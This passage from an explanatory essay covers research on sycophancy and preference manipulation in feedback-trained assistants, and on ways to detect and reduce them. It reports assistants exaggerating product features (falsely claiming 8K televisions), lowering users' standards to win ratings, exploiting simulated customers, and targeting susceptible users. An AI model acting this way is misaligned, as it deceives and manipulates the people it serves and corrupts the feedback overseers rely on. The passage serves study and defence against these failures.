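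The method is therefore safe only if the person's preferences are *stable*, meaning that unplanned effects on them are unlikely to do harm. One bad example can show that preferences are unstable, but proving that they are stable is hard. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. This argument is weaker for someone who hears mostly from one assistant.

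### Feedback after the outcome

Someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is partly rating their own expectations, and the assistant can raise those by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating until the consequences are known. Since it would be slow, and sometimes unethical, to expose people to bad outcomes for the sake of training, they simulate them:

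1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer needed.
3. The simulated customer compares the service with another assistant's in the light of these outcomes.
4. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

The simulated outcomes can contain errors and still remove the incentive to exaggerate, as long as they don't depend on what the assistant claimed.

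The researchers measured the customer's real benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. When they trained a model on immediate feedback, simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

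They then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement and could ask about the price and the feature they needed. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, which counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
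|---|---|---|
| **First rating (out of 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after the outcome (out of 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Real benefit** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

The two models' first ratings were almost identical, so a company testing them on immediate satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. But on average, people advised by the model trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing.

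Participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product, they would not have found out, just like the people whom the earlier assistant discouraged from booking. In simulation, Liang and colleagues also tried a fuller version called *oracle hindsight*, which gives the evaluator all the relevant information and could reveal missed opportunities. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, hindsight training improved the score only from 0.685 to 0.667.

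### When the person has already changed

The theory behind hindsight feedback treats the customer's preferences as fixed, and the researchers assigned the requirement in the study. Participants could be wrong about whether a television had 8K resolution, but the assistant couldn't change what counted as success.

If Alice's assistant tells her that fast food is harmless, a bad blood test may show her that the assistant was wrong, and she will then lower her rating. But in the original example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice has stopped worrying about her diet, so she may see the same result and still rate the assistant highly. Feedback given in hindsight corrects for false expectations about an outcome, but it can reward an agent for lowering the person's standards. Waiting longer for the rating may make this worse, because the agent has more time to change the person.

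Developers could ask Alice at the start what result she would count as success and judge the outcome by that, though this risks holding her to a goal she no longer has. They could also show the outcome to someone who shares her original goal but has never used the assistant. If that person's rating differs widely from Alice's, a reviewer could look at the case before it enters the training data. The RLHS study did not test these safeguards.

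Simulated customers add another weakness. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that they may agree with a model's errors unless developers calibrate them against real users, and that the model can learn to exploit this during training. True outcomes don't improve the feedback if the simulated customer approves of the model's responses regardless of them.

Of these three methods, hindsight feedback has the most direct evidence from language models. The experiments on shift penalties and path-specific objectives used simulated recommenders and small games, so the effect of these two methods on a chat assistant is uncertain.

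### What developers and deployers can monitor

Developers can check whether a reward is likely to encourage undesired behaviour before they train on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training increases sycophancy when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards. This "reward tilt" predicted the direction in which models' behaviour changed. Developers can also have a model write many replies to each prompt, select the one with the highest reward, and see whether the selected replies become more harmful as the number of replies grows. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) did this with 360 prompts designed to bring out replies that could undermine people's judgement. A standard reward model, which scores replies as a human rater might, did not strongly prefer such replies. The paper warns that training with such a reward model may still be insufficient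 to prevent them if the ratings mostly capture momentary satisfaction.

After release, a deployer can compare **reliance with accuracy**. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time throughout:

| | Users follow right answers | Users follow wrong answers | Overall reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Month 1** | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| **Month 6** | 95% | 80% | 92% |

Users have become twice as likely to follow a wrong answer, but overall reliance looks like growing satisfaction. The deployer can detect this only by checking which answers were right, at least for a random sample.

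**Concessions after pushback** also need a comparison. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends letting models write full replies and reporting how often they correct wrong answers alongside how often they abandon right ones. When models had no room to finish reasoning, interventions that suppressed sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. The net effect of changing answers depends on how accurate the model was at first. Suppose pushback makes a model abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. A model that was right 80% of the time would lose 8 percentage points and gain 6, for a net loss of 2, while one that was right 70% of the time would lose 7 and gain 9, for a net gain of 2.

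*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent record its claims and its confidence in them before it reads the user's reply. If the agent then concedes, a reviewer can check whether the reply contained new evidence or only displeasure. Some standard pushback tests have become too easy, so a good score isn't enough to rule out sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), leading models showed almost no sycophancy on one such test, but one of them accepted the user's framing half the time on ten prompts about personal conflicts.

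Averages and random samples can miss harm to small groups of users, such as the susceptible 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A deployer should therefore sample more from groups that may be at risk. But if it checks 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will look harmed by chance, so it should confirm any finding with new data. The deployer may also pick the wrong groups, since a model can learn to target people by something as irrelevant as their favourite colour.

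### The limits of interaction logs

Even very large logs can mislead because assistants give different people different replies. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that gives more facts to people with homework questions than to people asking about relationships. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 80% of the homework group and 40% of the relationship group return the next day, whatever the reply. If the chatbot includes facts in 90% of homework replies and 10% of relationship replies, 76% of people who receive facts return, compared with 44% of those who don't, even though the facts make no difference.

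Chatbots choose their replies partly at random, and Athey and colleagues use this randomness to correct the error. For each reply, the developer also logs another that the model could have sent but didn't, along with how likely it was relative to the reply the user saw. Giving more weight to the less likely cases balances the groups, and in the example both return rates become 60%. The developer doesn't need to run a special experiment, but generating a second reply takes more computation.

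The method estimates the effect of a feature as the model produces it, so if warm replies also tend to contain more praise, the estimate includes the effects of both. It also measures only the outcome the developer logs, so a company could use it to find which features increase engagement. To test whether months of flattery change someone, developers would still need to assign people to different versions of the assistant for months, because varying one reply at a time can't reproduce the accumulated effect.

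An observer also can't always tell from logs of people's choices why they made them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. If a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but Alice remembers 40% of its bad meals as good, her experience of it is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% good. If she misremembers other restaurants in the same way, her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose restaurants really are as good as Alice remembers hers. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of data on choices alone can distinguish the two people. In their simulations, every method they tried was right about half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also knew how good the meals really were could tell the two apart.

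Confirmation bias is different because it grows with confidence, so the more Alice trusts a restaurant, the more she discounts its bad meals. It isn't known whether choices alone could reveal this bias, but an experiment can. In simulations, the researchers made a favourite option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up, while biased users kept choosing it. The researchers could clearly tell the two groups apart after 16 rounds if they forced users to keep choosing that option, and after 27 if users could choose freely. The same test can completely fail to detect a fixed bias that doesn't depend on confidence.

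Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users and say developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with counter-evidence that anyone can verify. For example, an assistant could show Alice accurate reviews of her favourite restaurant and see whether she reconsiders. If she keeps going, she may be biased, or she may like the place for reasons the reviews don't cover.
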